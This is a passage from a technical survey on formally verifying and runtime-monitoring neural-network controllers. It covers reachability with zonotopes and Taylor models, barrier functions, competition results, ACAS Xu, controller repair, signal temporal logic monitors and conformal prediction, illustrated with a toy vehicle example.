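The zonotope for the vehicle's first step was 1.0625 + 0.625·ε₁ + 0.0625·ε₂, where ε₁ stands for the starting distance and ε₂ for the error in approximating the ReLU. The corresponding Taylor model keeps the first two terms and replaces the third with the remainder [−0.0625, 0.0625]. In the second step the speed is exactly half the distance. Subtracting it from the distance correctly halves the polynomial, to 0.53125 + 0.3125·ε₁. But the remainders are plain intervals, so their widths add instead of cancelling, and the new remainder is [−0.09375, 0.09375]. The remainder grows by half at every step, and after three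 seconds the computed set includes the wall.

*Symbolic remainders* solve this by keeping the remainder ε₂ as a symbol. The verifier records how each later step scales ε₂ and substitutes its range only when computing numerical bounds. The subtraction then gives 0.0625·ε₂ − 0.03125·ε₂ = 0.03125·ε₂, so the error shrinks along with the true set.

| Time | True set | Intervals, from the exact set at 1 s | Taylor model, interval remainder | Taylor model, symbolic remainder |
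|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | [0.5, 1.75] | [0.5, 1.75] | [0.375, 1.75] | [0.375, 1.75] |
| 2 s | [0.25, 0.875] | [−0.375, 1.5] | [0.125, 0.938] | [0.188, 0.875] |
| 3 s | [0.125, 0.438] | [−1.125, 1.5] | [−0.031, 0.563] | [0.094, 0.438] |

Every approximation at every step adds a symbol that the tool must track, so over a long horizon the tool eventually has to merge some of them.

Sasaki and colleagues compare tools that combine these ideas in different ways. CROWN-Reach uses Taylor models for the plant and joins them symbolically to linear bounds on the network. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but zonotopes for the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can describe curved sets because they allow products of noise variables.

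### Motion between control updates

The vehicle holds its speed for a whole second, so its distance falls steadily from p to p − v, and checking the distance at the start and end of that second is enough. For plants with less simple motion, checking only those two points can miss a violation. A drone, for example, might dip below its minimum height and climb back before the controller next reads the state.

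Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, compute two sets for each control step. The first contains every state the plant can be in at the next control update, and the second, the *tube*, contains every state it can pass through on the way. The safety check uses the tube, but the next step starts from the first set only.

Taylor models can provide both sets if time is one of the polynomial's variables. Evaluating the polynomial over the whole time step gives the tube, and evaluating it at the last instant gives the set at the next update. The difference matters on a competition benchmark where a car must reach a goal region within 10 seconds. In simulations the car arrives only at the last moment, and JuliaReach got a more precise result by evaluating the Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds.

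### Proofs without a time limit

A proof for a fixed number of steps can be enough for a single manoeuvre, or for a system that recomputes its reachable set during operation. For the vehicle, the earlier hand check covers every step, because if p is at least 0, N(p) is at most p/2, so the next distance is at least p/2 and therefore also at least 0.

The set of all p ≥ 0 is an *invariant*, a set that no run of the closed loop can leave. To prove safety with an invariant, a verifier must show that the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that one step from any state in the set ends in the set. Only the last condition involves the network and the plant, and it covers a single step, so no error can accumulate.

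Reachability analysis sometimes finds an invariant by itself. Kresse and colleagues stop when the set for one step lies inside the set for the step before, since every later set must then lie inside that earlier set too. This test never succeeds for the vehicle starting in [1, 3], even with exact sets, because the shortest possible distance halves every second and each set reaches closer to the wall than the last. If the verifier starts from the larger set [0, 3], linear bounds give [0, 1.75] after one step, which completes the proof, but someone has to think of the larger set first.

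### Barrier functions

An invariant in several dimensions usually has a curved boundary, which a function can describe more conveniently than a list of boxes. A *barrier function* h assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

- h(x) > 0 for every starting state x.
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0, where g is one step of the closed loop.

The third condition prevents any run from crossing from the non-negative side to the negative side, where all unsafe states lie. For the vehicle, h(p) = p satisfies all three conditions.

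If a plant moves continuously, the third condition concerns the rate at which h changes. Li and colleagues state it as

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0, where f is now the plant's rate of change. The left side is the rate of change of h along a run. The value of h may fall, but never faster than exponential decay, so a run that starts with h above zero never reaches zero.

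A good barrier function also has to be negative at some states that are not yet unsafe. A car 1 metre from a wall at 100 km/h has not crashed, but it can no longer brake in time. Kresse and colleagues call the states from which a violation is unavoidable the *losing set*. For the car, h could be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. A control envelope uses similar reasoning to limit the allowed actions, instead of certifying one particular controller.

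Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input, while the region where h is non-negative is rarely a box. Li and colleagues note that requiring the condition on the next step to hold across the whole surrounding box would often fail even for a valid function. They instead verify that, at every point in the box, either h(x) < 0 or the condition holds. Branch and bound can then discard any part of the box where h is clearly negative.

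### Learning a barrier function and then verifying it

The difficulty has moved from computing sets to finding h. For simple plants an engineer may derive it from physics. Otherwise a program can train a second neural network to serve as h, as Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, explains. The method alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner samples states and trains h with a loss that penalises violations of the conditions at those states.
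2. The verifier searches the entire domain for a state where a condition fails, typically with an SMT solver.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again. If the solver proves that none exists, h is a barrier function.

This is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS). Abate's group built a tool for it, FOSSIL, which can train the controller at the same time. Unreliable training doesn't affect soundness, because the proof depends only on the final check.

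The loop may never finish, however. Suppose the learner for the vehicle tries functions of the form h(p) = p − c and begins with c = 0.6. The verifier returns p = 0.6 as a counterexample because h is zero there but negative at the next distance, 0.3. If the learner then tries c = 0.3, the verifier returns p = 0.3, and so on. Only c = 0 works, and a learner that keeps halving c never reaches 0. Failing to find a barrier function is therefore not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

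Abate also describes a variant by Rickard and colleagues that drops the solver to handle larger systems. Its guarantee is statistical, derived from the training samples, and is weaker than a proof for every state.

### What current tools can prove

The ARCH-COMP competition provides the best comparison of closed-loop verifiers. In the July 2026 edition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Together they settled ten, either by proving the property or by finding a genuine violation. For one of the ten, an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, they used simplified versions that fix how the pilot responds. The other two benchmarks remain open. The table shows some of the harder cases for three of the tools. The fourth, immrax, analysed closed loops with continuous updates and submitted results for only five benchmarks.

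| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 14 min |
| Robot navigation, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | smaller starting set only | unknown | no result |
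| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | smaller starting set only |

None of the three tools is best on every problem. CORA was about a hundred times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it could not determine whether the double pendulum met its specification.

CartPole is hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property covers 10 seconds, so the proof must cover 500 control steps. CORA succeeded only after the starting range of each of the four state variables was reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. For docking, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a solution to this nonlinear requirement. That is probably only part of the reason. The CORA team reports that its reachable set "explodes over time" while simulated runs look stable,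 and this growth would be a problem for a simpler requirement too.

The two navigation controllers do the same task and have the same architecture, but the developers trained the second on sets of states instead of single states. For the second controller, CORA needed about 2 seconds instead of almost 7 minutes, and CROWN-Reach needed to split the starting set into 25 pieces instead of 640. Anyone who can still choose how to train the controller may gain more from training on sets than from a better verifier.

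Progress from year to year has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks, and the same two were open. The main change in 2026 was speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers can analyse much larger networks in isolation, so the repeated interaction with the plant seems to be the bottleneck.

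### ACAS Xu: correct answers, unsafe encounters

Verifying only the network's inputs and outputs is not enough to prove that the closed loop is safe. For the vehicle, one might prove that the speed is at most 1 metre per second whenever the wall is within 2 metres. A controller that always drives at 0.5 metres per second has this property but still hits the wall.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. Its developers compressed the very large lookup table in the original design by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. These networks became a standard test for verifiers, and researchers proved input-output properties such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn". But such a property does not guarantee that the turn is sharp enough, or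 that the network won't reverse its advice a second later.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same height, into small sets.
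2. For each set and each possible piece of advice, compute exactly which states lead there one second later.
3. Round those states to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and keep the states where it really gives that advice.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in this part of the unsafe set. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of the system's range, more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

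Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the method can run the network instead of bounding its outputs. The proof therefore applies to a controller that rounds its inputs in the same way. When the proof failed, Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

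The favourable assumptions strengthen this negative result, because a system that fails with perfect sensors and an aircraft that follows every command cannot be safe in general. The same assumptions would weaken a positive result, as would checking for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the maximum speeds in the study close at 2,400 feet per second, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. The finding concerns an early prototype, so it is not evidence that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

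### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A failed proof shows where the reachable set touches the unsafe states, but the mistake may lie many steps earlier. If a car is already going too fast to stop in time, changing its last action won't help. Retraining can correct the earlier actions, but it also changes the controller's behavior everywhere else and may cause new failures.

Kresse and colleagues present ReachECO, a more targeted method for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one fixed action per cell. This makes reachability analysis easier, because the action within a cell is known exactly and the verifier doesn't have to bound a network's output. Kresse and colleagues use *differentiable weightless controllers*, which consist mainly of small lookup tables instead of multiplications by weights. These controllers can be trained with gradient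 descent, and the finished controller is a digital circuit.

ReachECO runs reachability analysis forwards until some action leads to an unsafe state or into the known part of the losing set. It then looks for a different action after which the controller can continue safely. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches again, requiring a safe continuation that is one step longer. It adds states to the losing set when it proves that no actions can keep the system safe from there, so later searches can avoid them immediately. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for an assignment that satisfies them all while staying close to the original controller. The analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

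The result is a small circuit that adds a correction in the repaired cells and zero everywhere else. Kresse and colleagues prove that a controller returned by ReachECO is safe for the stated horizon, provided that the computed sets and tubes are over-approximations. They also prove that the procedure always ends, though it may end with "unknown". If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever there is one that the verifier can confirm with its approximations, but they say that an exhaustive search usually takes too much computation.

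In a car-following task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took 19 seconds on average when the method was given only the set of unsafe states and tried full braking as its one alternative action. When it was also given the exact losing set, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the policy. Retraining the same kind of controller on the failures that a verifier found took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the policy. The repaired controllers' average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

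In a second task, a car had to avoid an obstacle. The original controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but reachability analysis failed after three steps. ReachECO fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contained rare real failures or only false alarms from the over-approximation. If they were false alarms, the repair changed a safe controller only because the verifier was imprecise. That seems acceptable for obtaining a proof, since so few cells were affected.

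They also repaired three controllers for spacecraft docking and proved them safe until docking. This does not solve the competition's docking benchmark, which requires a proof about one particular conventional network. All three tasks have few state variables, and the search needs a lot of computation when the decisive mistake lies many steps before the violation. In the car-following task with a smaller starting set, repair took 163 seconds on average without learning the losing set, 29 seconds when ReachECO learned it during repair, and 3 seconds when it was given the exact set at the start.

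## How is the same property checked while the controller runs?

For a requirement such as "p is never negative", a monitor needs only one comparison per second. But it can't observe the rest of the run, the states between samples or the exact state behind a noisy reading.

### Signal temporal logic and the satisfaction margin

A requirement such as "if the gap falls below 10 metres, it must recover within four seconds and stay there for two" is easy to misread. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, gives such requirements an exact meaning. Its basic statements have the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a function of the state. "Not", "and" and "or" combine them, and three operators refer to a time window:

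- **always[a,b] φ**: φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now.
- **eventually[a,b] φ**: φ holds at some moment in that window.
- **φ until[a,b] ψ**: ψ holds at some moment in that window, and φ holds at every moment before it.

A run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, but STL also has a *satisfaction margin*, a number for how clearly it does so. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the usual recursive rules:

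| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | minus the margin of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| always[a,b] φ | the smallest margin of φ between t + a and t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the largest margin of φ between t + a and t + b |

For "φ until ψ", the monitor considers each moment s in the window and takes the smaller of the margin of ψ at s and the smallest margin of φ before s. The result is the largest of these values over all s.

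Starting 3 metres from the wall, the vehicle is at distances of 3, 1.75, 0.875 and 0.4375 metres at steps 0 to 3. For always[0,3] p ≥ 0, the margin is the smallest of these distances, 0.4375. For eventually[0,3] p ≤ 0.5, h(p) is 0.5 − p, which takes the values −2.5, −1.25, −0.375 and 0.0625, and the margin is the largest of these, 0.0625. Both properties hold, but the vehicle passed the half-metre mark by only about 6 centimetres.

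A run satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. A margin of zero is inconclusive, because p ≥ 0 and p > 0 have the same margin. In *RTAMT*, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) illustrate why a numeric margin is useful with two runs of a conventional controller whose output must not exceed 1.1. The margins are +0.048 and −0.198, so an engineer can see that the first run only just passed and how far the second overshot.

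The size of the margin can mislead, though. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that a formula about both distance and speed compares metres with metres per second. The sign is still correct, but the size has no physical meaning unless the designer rescales the quantities first. A margin can also be positive because the situation the formula covers never arose. For example, if every request must receive a grant within five steps, a run without requests satisfies the formula but gives no evidence about how the system responds to requests.

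### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Suppose the vehicle has to satisfy always[0,10] p ≥ 0 and three seconds have passed. Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval for the margin that covers every possible continuation. Each future distance could be anything from −∞ to ∞. The final margin is the minimum of those unknown distances and the four observed ones, so it lies between −∞ and 0.4375.

A violation is certain once the upper end of the interval falls below zero, and success is certain once the lower end rises above zero. For "always", one negative reading makes the upper end negative, so the monitor can report a violation at once. The lower end stays at −∞ until the last reading arrives at 10 seconds, so the monitor can't report success before then.

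For an "eventually" property, the monitor can report success early but can report failure only at the end of the window. The margin of eventually[0,10] p ≤ 0.5 is already at least 0.0625 after three seconds, so the monitor can report success then. If p had stayed above 0.5, the monitor could not have reported failure until the ten seconds were over.

The monitor doesn't have to store every reading. For a sliding "always" window, it can discard an earlier distance as soon as it receives a smaller one, because the earlier one leaves the window first and can no longer be the minimum. While the vehicle approaches the wall, each distance is smaller than the last, so the monitor needs to store only one number. In most of their experiments, Deshmukh and colleagues saved 10–20% of simulation time by stopping runs once the verdict was certain, and the monitor added less than 1% to the simulation time.

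Their recursive rules do not give the exact interval for every formula, contrary to what they state. For example, every distance p at a future moment satisfies "p ≤ 1 or p ≥ 0.5" with a margin of at least 0.25, but the rules give each half the interval from −∞ to ∞, and therefore the whole formula too. The rules treat the two halves as independent, although both depend on p, just as interval analysis treated the vehicle's speed and distance as independent. The result is an over-approximation, so definite verdicts are still true, but some come later than necessary.

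RTAMT, the tool that Yamaguchi and colleagues built, uses a simpler method for formulas with bounded windows and postpones the evaluation until all the relevant readings are available. The monitor in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026) instead returns "true", "false" or "unknown" at every tick of the program's clock. In one example, a car's cruise control must satisfy always[2,6] eventually[1,4] (gap ≥ 6 metres), which means that for each tick from 2 to 6, the gap must be at least 6 metres at some point between 1 and 4 ticks later. The formula covers the run up to tick 10, but the monitor confirmed it at tick 7, because the gap was safe then and this met the last requirement, which starts at tick 6.

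### Which properties a finite run can settle

With a bounded window, every STL formula gets a definite verdict in the end, provided that no readings are missing. Without a time limit, the answer depends on the formula:

| Requirement, with no time limit | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| always p ≥ 0 | no | yes |
| eventually p ≤ 0.5 | yes | no |
| eventually always p ≤ 0.5 | no | no |

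The property in the last row is a form of stability, the requirement that a system settles and stays settled. Observing the vehicle cannot show whether this property holds, however long the observation lasts, because a vehicle that has been within half a metre for an hour may still drive away, and one that is further away may still arrive and stay. The formula for the closed loop gives a one-line proof of the property, since the distance at least halves each second once it is below 2 metres.

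Kenwright and colleagues allow an unlimited "always" only as the outermost operator. Engineers can instead express stability as a requirement with deadlines. In an example from Chalupa and colleagues, a signal must settle within 10 time units of a disturbance into a band of ±0.5 around some constant level and stay there for 8 time units. The verdict is therefore available after 18 time units.

STL can express this requirement if the level is known in advance. If any level will do, the formula must include "there is a value r such that", which requires the richer logic that Chalupa and colleagues monitor. In their example, the signal ranged from 1.75 to 3 in the 8-unit stretch where it varied least. The best level is the midpoint, 2.375, and the signal deviates from it by up to 0.625. The allowed deviation is 0.5, so the margin is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. The deadlines make the requirement monitorable,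 but they also change it, because a signal that stays in the band for 8 units and then diverges would pass.

### Why no single run can confirm local robustness

Local robustness compares the network's outputs on different inputs. For the vehicle, one might require that changing p by up to 0.1 metres changes the speed by at most 0.05 metres per second. N has this property because its slope is never more than 0.5, and a verifier can prove it.

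A monitor that only observes the run receives one input at a time. At p = 1.75 the network outputs 0.875, and the run doesn't contain the output at 1.8. A second network could agree with N everywhere except near 1.8, where it outputs 5. From 3 metres, both networks produce the same run, although only N is locally robust. The monitor has to return the same verdict for both, so if it confirms robustness for N, it is wrong about the second network. Observing for longer doesn't help, because the vehicle never visits 1.8 on this run.

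A run can occasionally produce a counterexample to local robustness, when the vehicle visits two nearby distances and the network outputs speeds that differ by more than the limit. To confirm the property, a monitor would have to check the network's outputs for all of the infinitely many nearby inputs, including those the vehicle never encountered, which requires formal verification.

The STL term for the satisfaction margin, "robustness", can be confusing here. A margin of 0.4375 means that the run would still have been safe if all the recorded distances had been up to 0.4375 metres smaller. It does not show what the network would have done at those distances.

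### Missing samples and noisy sensors

A monitor receives samples of a signal, so its verdict about the time between samples depends on an assumption. Deshmukh and colleagues assume that the signal keeps its last value until the next sample. Under this assumption, the monitor can miss a violation if the signal dips below the limit and recovers between samples.

Suppose the reading at 2 seconds is lost, so the monitor has only 3, 1.75 and 0.4375, from 0, 1 and 3 seconds. The cautious approach is to treat the missing distance like a future one and allow every value. The monitor can then never confirm always[0,3] p ≥ 0, even after the window has closed, but a negative reading at any other time would still prove a violation.

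A bound on the vehicle's motion can restore the positive verdict. The vehicle was at 1.75 metres and, two seconds later, at 0.4375 metres. If it moves at no more than 1 metre per second in either direction, it cannot have come closer than about 0.09 metres in between, so the run was safe. If the limit is 1.25 metres per second, a brief collision is possible and the verdict has to be "unknown". The model-bounded monitors from the first section fill gaps in this way.

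If noise makes the sensor wrong by at most e metres, each distance is also wrong by at most e. Taking minimums and maximums cannot increase the largest error, so the margin of any formula that compares p with constants is wrong by at most e too. A monitor is therefore sound if it returns a definite verdict only when the measured margin is more than e from zero.

This partly fixes the problem with the faulty sensor from the first section, which showed about 0.07 metres when the vehicle hit the wall. With e = 0.1, the true margin lies between −0.03 and 0.17, so the monitor returns "unknown" instead of reporting no violation. But one second earlier the sensor measured 0.1375 and the monitor correctly reported that the vehicle was still clear, so the verdict changes too late to prevent the collision. The method also requires the sensor error to stay within e, and a broken sensor can exceed that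 bound.

### Predicting with a plant model

The monitors described so far allow any continuation, including physically impossible ones, so they usually report a collision only when it happens. *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses a plant model to exclude impossible continuations. An unfinished run is then *violated* if no sequence of allowed actions can still satisfy the formula, and *feasible* if at least one can.

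Before deployment, they compute the *feasible set* X(k) for each time step k, which contains the states from which success is still possible. For the property "always in H until step T", their theorem reduces to a backward recursion:

X(T) = H,  X(k) = H ∩ {x : f(x, u) is in X(k+1) for some allowed action u}.

A formula with several parts has a separate set for each combination of parts that the run has yet to fulfil. During operation, the monitor only checks whether the current state is in the set for the parts that remain.

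Suppose the vehicle's motor cannot run slower than 0.2 metres per second and raises any lower command to that speed. The requirement is always[0,10] p ≥ 0. At 10 seconds the feasible distances are p ≥ 0, at 9 seconds p ≥ 0.2, and so on back to p ≥ 1.8 at 1 second and p ≥ 2 at the start. The run from 3 metres begins in the feasible set. After one second the vehicle is at 1.75 metres, which is below 1.8, so the monitor raises the alarm. The vehicle collides in the sixth second, and a monitor without a model would give no warning before then.

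Yu and colleagues tested this on a heating system that had to bring a room to between 20 and 25 °C within 8 minutes and keep it there from minute 10 to minute 15. In two runs, the monitor established at minutes 4 and 10 that failure was inevitable, while a monitor without a model could not yet give a verdict. In a third run, it established at minute 14 that the room would stay in range whatever the heater did in the last minute.

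A "feasible" verdict guarantees only that some sequence of actions would succeed, not that the network will choose it. The vehicle's run was feasible at 3 metres because a slower start would have kept it clear of the wall for 10 seconds, but the network started fast. A "satisfied" verdict requires success under every allowed action, and in two of the four case studies hardly any states met this requirement. Predicting what the network will do requires reachability analysis from the current state, which takes much more computation than a lookup.

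Exact feasible sets are hard to compute for nonlinear plants, so the monitor may have to use an approximation. If the approximate set is too large, every alarm is correct, but the monitor can miss a run that is already certain to violate the property. If the set is too small, the monitor detects every such run but can raise false alarms. Yu and colleagues recommend the smaller set for safety-critical systems. The computation grows linearly with the time horizon but may grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

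*Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) extends the method to nested operators such as "eventually always". It proves that its monitor gives no false alarms and no missed alarms. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result that only trivial properties have sound and complete monitors, because the monitor can withdraw a "feasible" verdict at the next step.

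The proof assumes an exact plant model, so a change in the plant can make the monitor wrong. Unusual starting positions don't affect the method because it uses no data about typical runs. If wear raises the vehicle's minimum speed to 0.35 metres per second, the vehicle needs a starting distance of 3.5 metres to avoid a collision for 10 seconds. The monitor still uses the old limit of 2 metres, so it classifies a start at 3 metres as feasible even though a collision is already inevitable.

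### Predicting from recorded runs

If there is no good plant model, a monitor can learn to predict from recorded runs. The predictions will sometimes be wrong, and *conformal prediction* is a statistical method for bounding how wrong they are. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it as follows:

1. Train a predictor on some of the runs. It receives the first part of a run and predicts the rest.
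2. On each of K other runs, the calibration runs, let it predict from the same moment t. Compute the error R, the predicted margin minus the true margin. A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Choose a failure probability δ, such as 0.05. Sort the errors and let C be the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. During operation, return "safe" if the predicted margin at time t is greater than C.

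The theorem is

P(true margin ≥ predicted margin − C) ≥ 1 − δ.

The theorem assumes that the new run and the K calibration runs are independent draws from the same distribution and that the formula has a bounded window. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds C is at most δ. The theorem holds for any program used as the predictor, but a poor predictor makes C large, so the monitor rarely returns "safe". For δ = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 calibration runs.

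Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on two neural network controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane through a long left turn. After the first 10 seconds, the car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre. With δ = 0.05 and 200 calibration runs per controller, the bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each. There was one false "safe" verdict for one controller and none for the other. In a simulation of an F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres, the bound held in 96 of 100 runs, with no false "safe" verdicts.

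The paper also describes a version that bounds the error of each predicted state instead of the margin. This version shows which part of the formula may be violated, but it has to divide δ by the number of predicted steps. With 200 steps and δ = 0.05, each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The aircraft study had enough, with 5,680, but the driving study had only 200.

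The theorem limits false "safe" verdicts to a fraction δ of all runs, not to a fraction δ of the runs that receive a "safe" verdict. If δ = 0.05 and the monitor returns "safe" for only 10% of runs, half of those verdicts could be wrong. The bound also applies only to a single moment t. If a monitor repeats the check every second, the total probability of an error can be much larger than δ.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) states that the true coverage is at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1) if the errors have a continuous distribution, so C is hardly larger than necessary for the given predictor.

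### When deployment differs from calibration

Developers often calibrate in a simulator and deploy in the real world, so the new run often doesn't come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume instead that the two distributions differ by at most a set amount, in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. One measure of this difference is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most ε, an event with probability δ − ε in the simulator has probability at most δ in deployment. The monitor can keep its guarantee by calibrating for the stricter failure probability δ − ε, with a small correction for the number of runs.

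A simulated F-16 altitude curve illustrates this, with added noise that has a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. With ε = 0.142 and δ = 0.2, the corrected monitor calibrates for a failure probability of about 0.058. Over 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration runs each, only the corrected monitor reached the intended 80% coverage.

If ε is as large as δ, C becomes infinite and the monitor can never return "safe". The shift in the aircraft example would therefore rule out any guarantee at the 5% level. A shift slightly smaller than δ still requires much more data. When δ = 0.05, a shift of ε = 0.049 raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 999. A designer who wants at most one failure in a thousand needs a simulator within 0.001 of reality, which seems unachievable for most physical systems.

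The bigger problem is that ε is unknown before deployment. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) used 800 runs from each distribution to estimate ε = 0.051 in a robot arm experiment, where the range of the box's starting positions was moved by one centimetre along each of two axes. Anyone with 800 deployment runs could calibrate on those instead and avoid the correction. Without them, ε is an assumption, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it works as a tuning parameter.

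Another approach gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble deployment. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this when learning STL formulas from data, with weights based on the estimated ratio between the deployment and calibration distributions. This also requires some deployment data, and errors in the estimated ratio weaken the guarantee.

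The monitor can itself cause a shift. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a controller with a safety override that takes over when the worst margin among the likely continuations is negative. A negative worst case means only that a violation is possible, so some of these interventions will be unnecessary. After an intervention, the run no longer resembles calibration runs recorded without the override, so the designer would have to calibrate again with the override active.

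### Monitors with proved code

These guarantees also depend on the monitor's code being correct. Kenwright and colleagues address this by automatically translating STL formulas into Lustre, a programming language whose industrial variant is common in aviation. The generated code keeps two truth values for each part of the formula, "certainly true" and "certainly false", and the verdict is "unknown" when neither is set.

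The correctness argument must show that the code for a bounded "until" returns the right verdict at every tick, and that it remains correct when the verdict of another formula replaces a simple comparison. "Always" and "eventually" are special cases of "until", so this covers all nested formulas with bounded windows. Kind2, a program that tries to prove properties of Lustre code, can also check the same monitor against the controller before deployment. The case studies use conventional controllers and very simple plant models, so it remains open whether this works for a neural network of realistic size.

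A proof checked by a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step, gives stronger evidence that a monitor is correct. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved a monitoring algorithm correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated an executable program from it. They found discrepancies when they compared its output with that of two unverified monitors. In *A Verified Online Monitor for Metric Temporal Logic with Quantitative Semantics* (2020), Chattopadhyay and Mamouras used another proof assistant, Coq, to verify a monitor that computes margins.

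Rounding is less of a problem for such monitors than for neural network verifiers. Once h(x) is computed, the margin rules only change signs and select the smallest or largest number, which a computer does exactly. For p ≥ 0, h(p) is the sensor reading itself, so the monitor's arithmetic adds no error.

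## Can one evaluation algorithm serve both sets of states and single runs?

A monitor and a verifier can use the same program, with the monitor applying it to numbers and the verifier to sets. For the vehicle, the program computes the speed from the distance, subtracts that speed from the distance to get the next distance, and computes the satisfaction margin of the safety property. An engineer could apply it to the number 3 to check the single run that starts at that distance, or to the interval [1, 3] to prove the property for every starting distance in that range.

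If the verifier and the monitor are separate programs, they can implement the same requirement differently. For example, if "within four seconds" includes the last moment in the verifier but not in the monitor, the monitor will raise alarms about runs that satisfy the requirement as verified. Sharing code prevents this mismatch. Whether the shared code is sound for both jobs depends on how each operation handles sets.

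### Inclusion functions

An *inclusion function* for a function f takes an input interval and returns an interval that contains every value of f on the input interval. In the terms of the second section, it is a sound abstract transformer for intervals. An inclusion function is *minimal* if it always returns the smallest such interval.

Most functions in a program are chains of simple operations. Replacing each operation with its own inclusion function gives a *natural inclusion function* for the whole chain. This function is sound by the same composition argument as for the layers of a network, but it may not be minimal. It also depends on how the programmer wrote the formula, as the two versions of p − v in the second section showed.

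Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) present npinterval in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*. The package adds an interval type to numpy, the standard Python library for numerical work, so that formulas written for ordinary numbers also run on intervals. They used it to bound the motion of a simulated vehicle whose neural network controller has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and acts four times a second. CROWN provided the bounds on the network, and npinterval provided those on the plant. The demonstration is not fully rigorous because they advanced the bounds in time with Euler's method, which has its own approximation error. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) describes general ways to build an inclusion function for a closed loop from those of its parts.

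### Interval signal temporal logic

The margin rules of STL use only sign changes, minimums and maximums, apart from the functions h in the basic comparisons h(x) ≥ 0. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, replace each of these with an inclusion function:

- The negative of [a, b] is [−b, −a].
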